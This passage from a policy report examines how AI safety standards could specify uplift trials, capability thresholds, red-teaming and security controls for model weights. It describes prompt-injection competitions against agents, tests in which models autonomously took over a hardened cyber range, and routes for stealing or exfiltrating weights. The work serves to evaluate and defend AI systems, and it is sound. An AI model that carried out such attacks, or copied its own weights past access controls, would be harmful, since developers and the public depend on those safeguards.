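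The design behind the figure of 4.16 is weaker. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, and the other 47 mostly did one task each. Some participants found test questions online. But the effect is too large for these faults to explain all of it, and novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. Novices can evidently now get good written answers in biology. The laboratory trial was too small to settle how much those answers help them do anything in practice.

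Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for either kind of measurement. The developers in Becker's study expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterward believed it had saved 20%, but it had slowed them down. In the laboratory trial, the people without models grew more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped, while the people who had them grew less convinced. A safety report that relies on participants' opinions of whether a model was useful should carry very little weight.

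### How long a result holds

The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. When the paper came out in February 2026, developers were already selling newer models.

Models can improve substantially in the six months between a trial's last session and its publication. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models then exceeded the faster trend too. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the length grows by a factor of 2.4 in six months. Biology capabilities may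 improve at a different pace, but probably not slowly enough for a two-year-old trial to reflect what current models can do.

Freezing the model for the length of a trial partly solves this, because every participant then uses the same version. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, so participants in different months would have been using different products. But a trial of a frozen model can't show what users could do with more practice, and a developer deciding on a release needs to know what people will be able to do with the model over the next few years.

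If a trial finds large uplift, later models will almost certainly provide at least as much unless their developers hold them back, but a finding of little uplift may be out of date by the next release. A standard could therefore give reassuring results an expiry date, perhaps six months, and require a new trial when an inexpensive automated test shows a large jump in ability. However, nobody yet knows what size of jump should trigger a trial, because models were already doing very well on biology benchmarks when Hong's novices failed.

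Hong and colleagues reported their work according to CONSORT, a checklist that medical journals use for randomised trials. A standard could now make this checklist, with the model version and the control group's tools added, a method requirement for any developer that relies on an uplift trial. Few organisations, though, could run a large enough trial before every release. Each participant in the laboratory trial had 156 hours of scheduled sessions, so two groups of 431, enough to detect a doubling from 5%, would need about 134,000 hours. An activity requirement to run a trial, or to explain publicly what evidence is used instead, is about the most that the current evidence supports.

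### Limits already in use

Several limits already exist. The simplest is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Under California's SB 53, developers have to report on safety if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

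A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European line. With 17 trillion tokens it is just over. Nobody thinks the extra two trillion tokens make a model dangerous, and the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. A compute threshold is attractive for the same reason as the old password rules, which is that anyone can check it. But it does much less damage, because it only decides which developers have to do further work. If it is too low, some companies have to pay for testing, but if it is too high, a dangerous model may escape attention, which is worse. A regulator therefore needs a way to add models that fall below the line, as the EU has.

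Companies' safety frameworks describe abilities instead. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", Anthropic has "AI Safety Levels", and OpenAI rates models as "High" or "Critical" in each area of severe risk. These descriptions come much closer to what people fear, but the wording is loose. OpenAI's 2025 definition of High for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. The framework doesn't specify whether a risk ratio of 1.4 would be meaningful, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree.

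In practice, companies get around this problem by acting before they are sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and Zhang and colleagues note that its uplift trials contributed to the decision. This is an informal version of the confidence-interval rule. It is a good habit, but it works only as long as the company would rather pay for safeguards than argue that they are unnecessary.

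NIST's guideline AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, takes the same approach. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, address it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and publish what they have done. The second draft, from January 2025, added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. It recommends judging a model by its marginal risk, another term for uplift, but sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold the model. In March 2026, after more than a year of comments and a change of government, NIST still listed the guideline as a second public draft.

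AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024, sets the most precise limits. It sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from hate speech to advice on suicide, and an automatic grader counts the answers that break its rules. The chatbot's grade depends mostly on how this count compares with that of a reference system, a composite of two small, openly available models.

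| Grade | Rule | Bad answers out of 12,000 in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers | Under 12 |
| Very Good | Under half the reference rate | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Up to 1.5 times the reference | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | Up to 3 times | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | Over 3 times | Over 360 |

A chatbot with 55 bad answers gets Very Good. The standard error of that count is about √55, or 7.4, so a fresh set of prompts could plausibly give anything from 40 to 70, and the upper part of that range is only Good. Changing the reference matters more. A chatbot with 100 bad answers is Good against a reference with 120, but if MLCommons switched to a safer reference with 60, the same chatbot would be Fair. That may be what a buyer wants, since it rewards keeping up with the field, but the grade doesn't measure how much harm 100 bad answers do. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold,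 a chosen target of 0.1%.

AILuminate has the merit of publishing numbers at all, but it measures whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to fairly ordinary requests, not how capable it is at dangerous tasks. A model could therefore be graded "Excellent" and still be the most capable hacking tool ever made.

None of these limits forbids a release. Crossing a compute threshold triggers paperwork and testing, crossing a capability level triggers stronger safeguards, and a bad AILuminate grade embarrasses the developer. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but it would have to justify withdrawing that particular model because the Act sets no numerical threshold for withdrawal.

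### A "Critical" rating and an outside test

The clearest outside test of a company's own limit came in December 2026. OpenAI treats a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach it.

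On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated company network for practising attacks. Both models took over Zero Energy unaided in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

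Progress had been rapid. In April 2026 the institute (AISI) had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

The December test is strong evidence that the models can break into a hardened network that nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence for the term "real-world", because the network had no active defenders. AISI had already acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. A human security team might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off, or might have missed it. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. In a standardised test, a laboratory would have to fix such an error and run the test again, because an attacker who starts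 further inside has less to do. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which is right for measuring ability but does not show how much an ordinary customer could do with the released product.

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on challenges labelled Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge labelled Elite. These results fit a model near the Critical line, but it is hard to say on which side, because OpenAI's definition doesn't state how many systems count as "many". The labels also need work, since they didn't match how difficult the challenges were for Sol, which did slightly better on Hard than on Easy.

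Neither test used a control group, but tests of software attacks may no longer need one. If a model can carry out a whole attack alone for $168, the user's skill hardly matters, and the model's performance on its own is a fair guide to how much it would help a novice. An automated range also costs far less to repeat than a trial with 153 people, so standards will probably require a test method for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity first. That requirement would need to include a fixed network, a version with defenders, and a rule for runs that don't finish.

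OpenAI decided what followed from the rating. Under the first edition of its framework, in December 2023, the company would not have deployed a model that still rated High after safeguards, or continued developing one that still rated Critical. The 2025 edition dropped ratings after safeguards, and the company now judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards. That may have been a reasonable decision, and defenders benefit from a tool that finds flaws before criminals do. But if the company can change the consequences of a threshold before a model reaches it, the threshold is more a statement of policy than a limit, however well an outsider confirms the measurement.

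### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

The main argument for leaving this decision to governments is that the company releasing a model collects the revenue, while the victims of an attack may never have heard of the company. Standards committees don't solve this problem, because many of their experts come from companies and almost none represent victims. Voters can also remove a government that gets the decision wrong. And governments know things that committees don't, such as how many groups are seriously trying to carry out an attack, which is needed to convert a risk ratio into an expected number of deaths.

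However, technical bodies in other fields routinely set safety limits. Residual-current devices cut the power when electricity leaks to earth, possibly through a person. International electrical standards set the limit at 30 milliamps for the type that protects people in homes. Engineers chose that figure without parliamentary debate, using decades of evidence on how currents of different sizes affect the heart, and it has saved many lives.

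Aviation has an even more striking number. A failure in an aircraft's systems that would destroy the aircraft must be so unlikely that it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. The guidance that accompanies the European rules for large aeroplanes explains where this comes from. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from system failures, which gives one in ten million. The rule-makers assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them:

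10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The calculation is crude and its figure of 100 is a guess, but it starts from a known accident rate and a decision that new aircraft should not exceed it.

The aviation example supports the other side, because regulators adopted the billion-hour figure and industry bodies wrote the methods for showing that a design meets it. The electrical example is a better reply, since a committee chose the number. But that committee knew how harm rises with current, and that relationship doesn't change over time. With misuse of AI, there is no accident rate to start from, attackers adapt to safeguards, and the results of the largest trial of its kind were consistent with both a fall in success and a doubling.

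So a committee could reasonably set limits for frequent, modest harms, where incident data will show within a year or two whether a limit was well chosen. For mass-casualty misuse, it should specify only the test and leave the limit to a government, much as happens in aviation. The standard could require the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio, measured by the stated method against the stated tools, to be below R, a number the government sets. So far, governments have not set one. Until they do, the standard should require the developer to set R and publish it before the trial begins, so that nobody can choose the limit after seeing the result.

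## How far can red-teaming be specified?

Benchmarks and uplift trials test a model on tasks chosen in advance, but attackers aren't limited to those tasks, so developers also use red-teaming to look for failures that nobody had listed. The name comes from the American military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in its exercises. Computer security specialists borrowed the term, then AI developers did, and it now covers several different activities.

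### Four activities under one name

In late 2023, NIST asked the public how it should write guidelines for red-teaming. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) advised the agency to define the term first. It listed several types of red-teaming, or four if in-house and outside experts count as one.

| Activity | What happens | Example |
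|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | Specialists look for faults in their own field | OpenAI paid 50 outside experts to spend 10–40 hours each on GPT-4 |
| Public competition | Large numbers of people look for faults, often for prizes | About 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 had 50 minutes each |
| Automated attack generation | A program writes attacks and learns from the results | Shade, an automated attacker that developers have used on leading models |
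| Adversary simulation | A team plays a particular attacker with a particular goal | At RAND, 14 teams of three planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet |

OpenAI's experts worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, and the DEF CON crowd worked about 1,800. A rule that counted only hours would treat the two exercises as equal. But a fault that takes a specialist three days to find won't turn up in a 50-minute session, however many people attend, and a crowd of 2,200 will try things that would never occur to 50 specialists. The RAND exercise compared teams with and without a model, so it is closer to an uplift trial than to either of these. Ee and colleagues wanted NIST to recommend such simulations for catastrophic misuse, but doubted they would be worth the cost for smaller risks.

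Official guidance at the time did not distinguish between these activities. President Biden's executive order defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which fits all four. A company told to red-team its model could therefore choose whichever was cheapest.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public exercises and 104 research papers and found that practice varied widely, with no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. In others, crowd workers or conference visitors spent 30–50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to provoke. Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems,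 and no developer decided against releasing its model.

Yet all six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore kept red-teaming as one method among several, and called the habit of offering it as an answer to every risk "security theater". Six exercises is a small sample, and companies may do more careful work in private. However, firms with red-teaming experience were also asking NIST for concrete guidance, so insiders were confused too.

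### Guides and unfinished standards

Much more guidance on red-teaming exists now. The guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) recommends trying individual prompts first and then attacking the whole system built around the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* calls for defining the scope and identifying likely threats, then designing and running attacks, and then assessing the risks. A separate OWASP project has produced two longer documents, and the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, SC 42, is working on two more.

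| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | Published January 2025 | A risk-based approach, from faults in the model to faults in the system around it |
| OWASP, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* 1.0 | Released by July 2026, then open for comment | Eight phases, from planning to repair |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Under development | Guidance on terms, planning, execution and reporting |
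| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Under development | Requirements and guidance on testing systems that generate text, including by red-teaming |

OWASP (2025) presented the *Guide* as a practical approach to evaluating vulnerabilities. The *Manual*, listed among the new documents on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, goes into more detail. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, testers work in eight phases: they plan the exercise, study the target, map the points where an attacker could reach it, attack, check whether the damage lasts or spreads, measure the consequences, score and report the results, and help with repairs. Companies that sell red-teaming have an interest in such a manual, and NeuralTrust notes that one of its techniques appears in the appendix. The phases may still be sound, but nobody seems to have tested whether two teams that follow them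 find the same faults.

The ISO/IEC documents will carry more formal weight. Both are technical specifications, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* was registered on 15 April 2025 and is scoped only as guidance, for every kind of AI system. Singapore announced its proposal for Part 8 in April 2026, according to Indiplomacy (2026). SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* calls it the first international standard of its kind, which is premature. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* records that a working group has prepared a draft, but the project is still at the registration stage. Part 8 builds on Part 7, so a delay to the general guidance could also delay Part 8.

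None of this settles what a red team should examine. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most exercises still focus on technical flaws in the model, whereas the older military and security practice questioned a whole plan. For example, an agent's model may resist every hostile prompt while a badly designed approval screen leads staff to approve everything.

### Two large competitions

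Evidence about red-teaming has improved more than the guidance on it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. The models were given false names and acted as agents with simulated tools. In one scenario, participants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Prizes totaled $171,800. Automated judges assessed the attacks first, and human experts reviewed difficult appeals.

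Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks produced 20–60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. These models are now old, so the results are not a reliable indication of how today's agents would do.

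A second competition, in late 2025, was smaller and stricter. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

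Under the rules, attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages they would rarely have in real life. But they had only one turn, so they could not adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. The rates are therefore better read as an upper bound for single-turn attacks than as a forecast.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The curve would have flattened towards the end if participants had been running out of working attacks. It did not, so many faults were still unfound when the competition ended.

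Gray Swan now repeats the event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty with prizes for attacks on agents in software that companies ship. New rounds keep the attacks current but make it harder to tell whether agents are improving.

### When two success rates can be compared

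The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The published average for the spring 2025 competition is 12.7%. The later competition recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Compared directly, these rates would suggest that agents had become four times safer in a few months.

The first competition's 12.7% success rate and the second's 3.2% measure different things. The 12.7% is a rate per user session, and a session could include many attempts. Per attempt, the first competition's success rate was about 3.4%. The second competition's rate rises to 12.8% if we count only the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted for judging after seeing the agent's response. The similarity between 3.4% and 3.2% does not show that agents stayed the same, since the models, the scenarios and the definition of success had all changed.

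Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, turn this into a general rule. An attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing and if both exercises measured them accurately. The Microsoft researchers give an example from published work in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method counted as successful if the best of 392 responses to a request was harmful, but the older method had only one response. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

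1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 98%. The new method may have been better, but the comparison could not establish that.

Grading causes a less visible problem. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will then average

t × α + f × (1 − α)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Their figures imply that t and f, the grader's true and false positive rates, are 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. The grader's overall accuracy would not show this difference.

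False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly scores 1% of failures as successes will report a success rate of about 1.9%, and more than half of the successes it reports will be mistakes. A standard should therefore require a person to check a sample of the grader's decisions for each system, including some attacks it scored as failures.

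The requests may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from one large study and judged that only one clearly broke the developer's policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. The study would count an answer to a harmless request as a successful attack, even though the model did nothing wrong.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) shows why a report needs more than one rate. The researchers paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and a version trained further to resist such attacks, and offered bounties for successful attacks.

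| | GPT-5-Mini | Version with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 |
| Success per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Tasks on which an attack succeeded | 36% | 12% |

A developer could advertise the 0.4% to reassure customers, and a critic could quote the 12% for the same model. The 12% is closer to what an operator needs to know, because real attackers try again, but it means little without the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices about attempts, aggregation and grading change the conclusions even within one benchmark.

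Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models are tested in the same exercise. In the second competition, each participant saw the models under random names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Effort still varied, and a few skilled people had a large influence. But a gap between results of 0.5% and 8.5% under those conditions is much better evidence of a real difference than the same gap between two companies' reports.

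### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a red team finds nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 failed attempts, the success rate per attempt could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

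| Attempts with no success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could have up to a 95% chance of success, whether that number is 30 or 30,000. Clean tests are reassuring only if the testers made many more attempts than any attacker will, and automated tools let an attacker make thousands with little effort.

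Even these bounds assume independent attempts, which red teams rarely make. If the 300 attempts are ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and the wording hardly matters, the effective sample is closer to ten and the upper bound is 26%.

Weaknesses also tend to cluster. If every attempt in *IH-Challenge* had the same independent 0.4% chance of success, 52 attempts per task would have broken about 19% of the tasks, but the testers broke only 12%. The most likely explanation is that some tasks were much weaker than others. An attacker who finds one of the weak tasks will succeed on considerably more than 0.4% of attempts.

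The larger difficulty is that the 300 attempts sample only the attacks the testers thought of, and no formula can extend the result to any others. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences whose designers had reported that 0% of attacks succeeded. Attackers then adapted to these defences and got through. The original tests may still have been accurate for the attacks they included.

A standard should not use "no successful attacks" as a pass mark, because a company could meet it most easily by hiring a weak red team and stopping early. A maximum success rate of 1% has the same fault, since adding 1,000 weak attacks to the test would lower the rate without making the system safer.

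### Why look for faults at all?

Red-teaming proves little when it finds nothing, but one confirmed successful attack shows that a weakness exists, however the attacks were sampled. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. Finding weaknesses this way can help improve a system, even though it cannot show that none are left.

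Fault-finding needs its own measures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six: how many distinct faults the team confirms in a given time, how many kinds of threat they cover, how severe they are, how many reported faults are false alarms, how many the team can reproduce, and how far they differ from known attacks. By these measures, a team that finds four serious new faults has done better than one that produces 4,000 versions of a known one. Automation helps with volume, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends it because manual work is slow and expensive, but would keep people in charge of strategy. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) treats red-teaming, contests and bug bounties as complementary.

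Some evidence suggests that repairs work. In *IH-Challenge*, extra training cut the share of tasks that testers broke from 36% to 12%, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained version. The training targeted tasks of this kind, so it may help less against unfamiliar attacks. No study seems to have compared serious incidents at companies that red-team thoroughly with those at similar companies that don't. The case for requiring red-teaming rests on the faults it has found and that were then repaired, which is enough to justify an activity requirement.

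### What a standard can fix

An activity requirement can still be fairly demanding. Feffer and colleagues drew up a set of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, and these questions already cover most of what a standard needs.

| Item | What the company should have to record |
|---|---|
| Scope | The type of red-teaming, the exact version, its tools and safeguards, and any known risks left untested |
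| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change |
| Access | Whether testers used the ordinary product, a version without safeguards, or the model's internals |
| Testers' skills | Their number, experience and pay, and their ties to the developer |
| Effort | Hours, attempts and computing cost for each kind of attack |
| Scoring | What counts as success, who or what decides, and the grader's error rates |
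| Reporting | Every confirmed fault with its severity, and who receives the details |
| Follow-up | Who must repair each fault, by when, and the result of a retest |

A standard should not prescribe the attacks. Ee and colleagues warned that rigid methods would soon be obsolete, and developers would also know from a published list exactly which attacks to train against. A standard should take particular care over access because, as with the cyber ranges, a test without safeguards does not show whether the safeguards work. How much access outside auditors should have is a separate question.

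Skill is the hardest item to specify, because qualifications are weak evidence that somebody is good at red-teaming. A better check would be to hide known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the team finds. A clean report on the real system deserves some weight if the team finds nine out of ten planted faults, but hardly any if it finds two. The *Manual* already lists recall, the share of real faults that a test detects, among its measures. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would not prove that the team is good enough, but a bad score would show fairly conclusively that it isn't.

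Standards bodies can already set a method requirement for scoring and effort that covers the arithmetic and the reporting. Any report that gives a success rate should state the rate per attempt, the share of tasks broken at least once and the number of attempts on each task. If no attempt succeeded, the report should give an upper bound on the success rate and explain why the attempts can be treated as independent. An analyst can do this in an afternoon. A method requirement for the whole red-teaming exercise would need a trial in which several teams test the same frozen system and compare the faults they find. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

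Follow-up matters at least as much as the testing, and companies have the least incentive to report it. OWASP's *Manual* recommends adding each successful attack to the automated tests that run whenever the software changes. Retests should also include new variations of the attack, because a developer can block one wording without fixing the weakness. Feffer and colleagues noted that an internal team may never recommend stopping a release, while an outside team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. A standard can't remove that conflict, but it can require a named executive to sign for each serious fault that remains at release and give the reasons in writing.

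## Which ordinary security controls can be specified for AI systems?

Most of an AI product is ordinary computing, so a red team can break into it without prompting the model. Staff and programs log in through accounts, data crosses networks, developers install packages from outside suppliers, and servers log who did what. The model itself is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

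Security specialists have protected accounts, networks and files for decades, so standards bodies can borrow much more here than they can for benchmarks or uplift trials. These controls won't cover everything, since no firewall stops a model from treating the text of a web page as an instruction. But AI systems still need them, because a thief who has an administrator's password can get in without tricking the model.

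### Adapting what already exists

NIST has three documents that adapt general security practice to AI: the overlays to its SP 800-53 catalogue, SP 800-218A on secure development, and the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). ETSI has one, EN 304 223.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 overlays | One outline, from January 2026; no public draft listed | Controls chosen from the general catalogue for five uses of AI |
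| SP 800-218A | Published July 2024 | Extra tasks for developers of generative models |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025; fuller draft planned for 2026 | AI concerns arranged under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; dated December 2025 | 13 principles, from design to disposal |

An overlay selects controls from the catalogue of more than 1,000 and explains how to apply them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The only outline so far covers predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applications, so the order of work is unhelpful for generative AI. NIST (2026) plans to put the project's content into two reports, IR 8605 and IR 8605A.

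SP 800-218A supplements the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guide to writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. NIST released a draft revision of that guide in December 2025, so the AI supplement will soon need checking against the revised version. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is broader, covering both the risks to AI systems and the use of AI in defence. In April, NIST (2026) called a working session on changes commenters had requested, and the project has since become NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The format, at least, is familiar, because NIST has written similar profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

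Only ETSI's EN 304 223 is a formal standard. It grew out of a British government code of practice, and its firmest provisions use "shall". For example, it requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its AI assets, but it mostly lets organisations choose their own methods. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for the AI Act, so following EN 304 223 doesn't by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity with the Act.

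### Who can open the weights?

Restricting access to model weights shows how a general security control can be applied in a way that an assessor can check. The relevant control in SP 800-53 is AC-6, least privilege, which gives each user, and each program acting for a user, only the access needed for an assigned task. A related entry requires regular reviews of who has which privileges, at a frequency the organisation must set. Another requires two people to approve selected actions.

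SP 800-218A applies this to AI by adding a task to protect weights from unauthorised access and change. It recommends least privilege, monitoring and, where the risk justifies them, stronger measures such as encryption or approval by several people. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA extends least privilege to AI agents and tells organisations to watch for channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. The overlay for developers should eventually map these recommendations to numbered controls, but NIST (2025) described the resources for that mapping as "pending".

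NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test the mechanism. The failures below are invented.

| Method | What the assessor does | What might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Compares the accounts that can read the weights with the recorded reasons for access | 41 accounts can read them; 12 have a reason |
| Examine | Goes through 90 days of access logs | A nightly backup copies the weights to an unlisted server |
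| Interview | Asks the approver how requests are decided | Every request from the research team goes through |
| Test | Tries to copy the files with one approval instead of two | The copy succeeds |

Two assessors would probably agree on most of these findings, but we can't assume the same of two red teams. The weak point is the list of places to inspect, because a developer may hold weights from several stages of training, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and copies on rented servers in other countries. An assessor who inspects the main store but misses a forgotten copy will pass a developer whose weights are still easy to steal.

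Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig found ransomware on company networks aimed at trained models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. A backup lets a company restore its model without paying a ransom, but it also gives thieves another copy to steal. A standard should therefore require the same access rules for every copy.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the kinds of attackers each level should probably stop.

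| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

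Each level adds measures to those of the level below, and the lower levels are mostly careful versions of normal company security. For SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in few places, reducing the number of people with access and preparing for a dishonest employee. Higher levels need measures that few companies have used, such as physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

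With outgoing data limited to a million bits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 93 days, compared with a little over two hours at a billion bits a second. The slower connection could still carry around 30,000 word fragments of ordinary answers every second. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Such limits slow a leak, but someone still has to notice it before the copy is complete.

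RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community. A model's weights have to be decrypted while it answers questions, so encrypting the stored file isn't enough. RAND wanted new hardware that would let people use a model without releasing its weights, much as a bank's security module uses a secret key without revealing it. It also wanted isolated networks for the most sensitive work. Both are awkward for a company that serves millions of customers and whose researchers run new experiments every day.

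RAND's SL5 sets a result requirement that security would probably stop a top-priority operation by a state, but nobody can test whether a company meets it. A failed attack by hired experts doesn't show what a thousand government specialists could do in three years. A standard can require the measures on RAND's list and have assessors check that they are present. It shouldn't certify that a company has reached SL5, or even SL4, as though somebody had measured it.

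### Do baseline controls work?

There is some evidence for the lower levels, much of it from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. The basic version is a verified self-assessment, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

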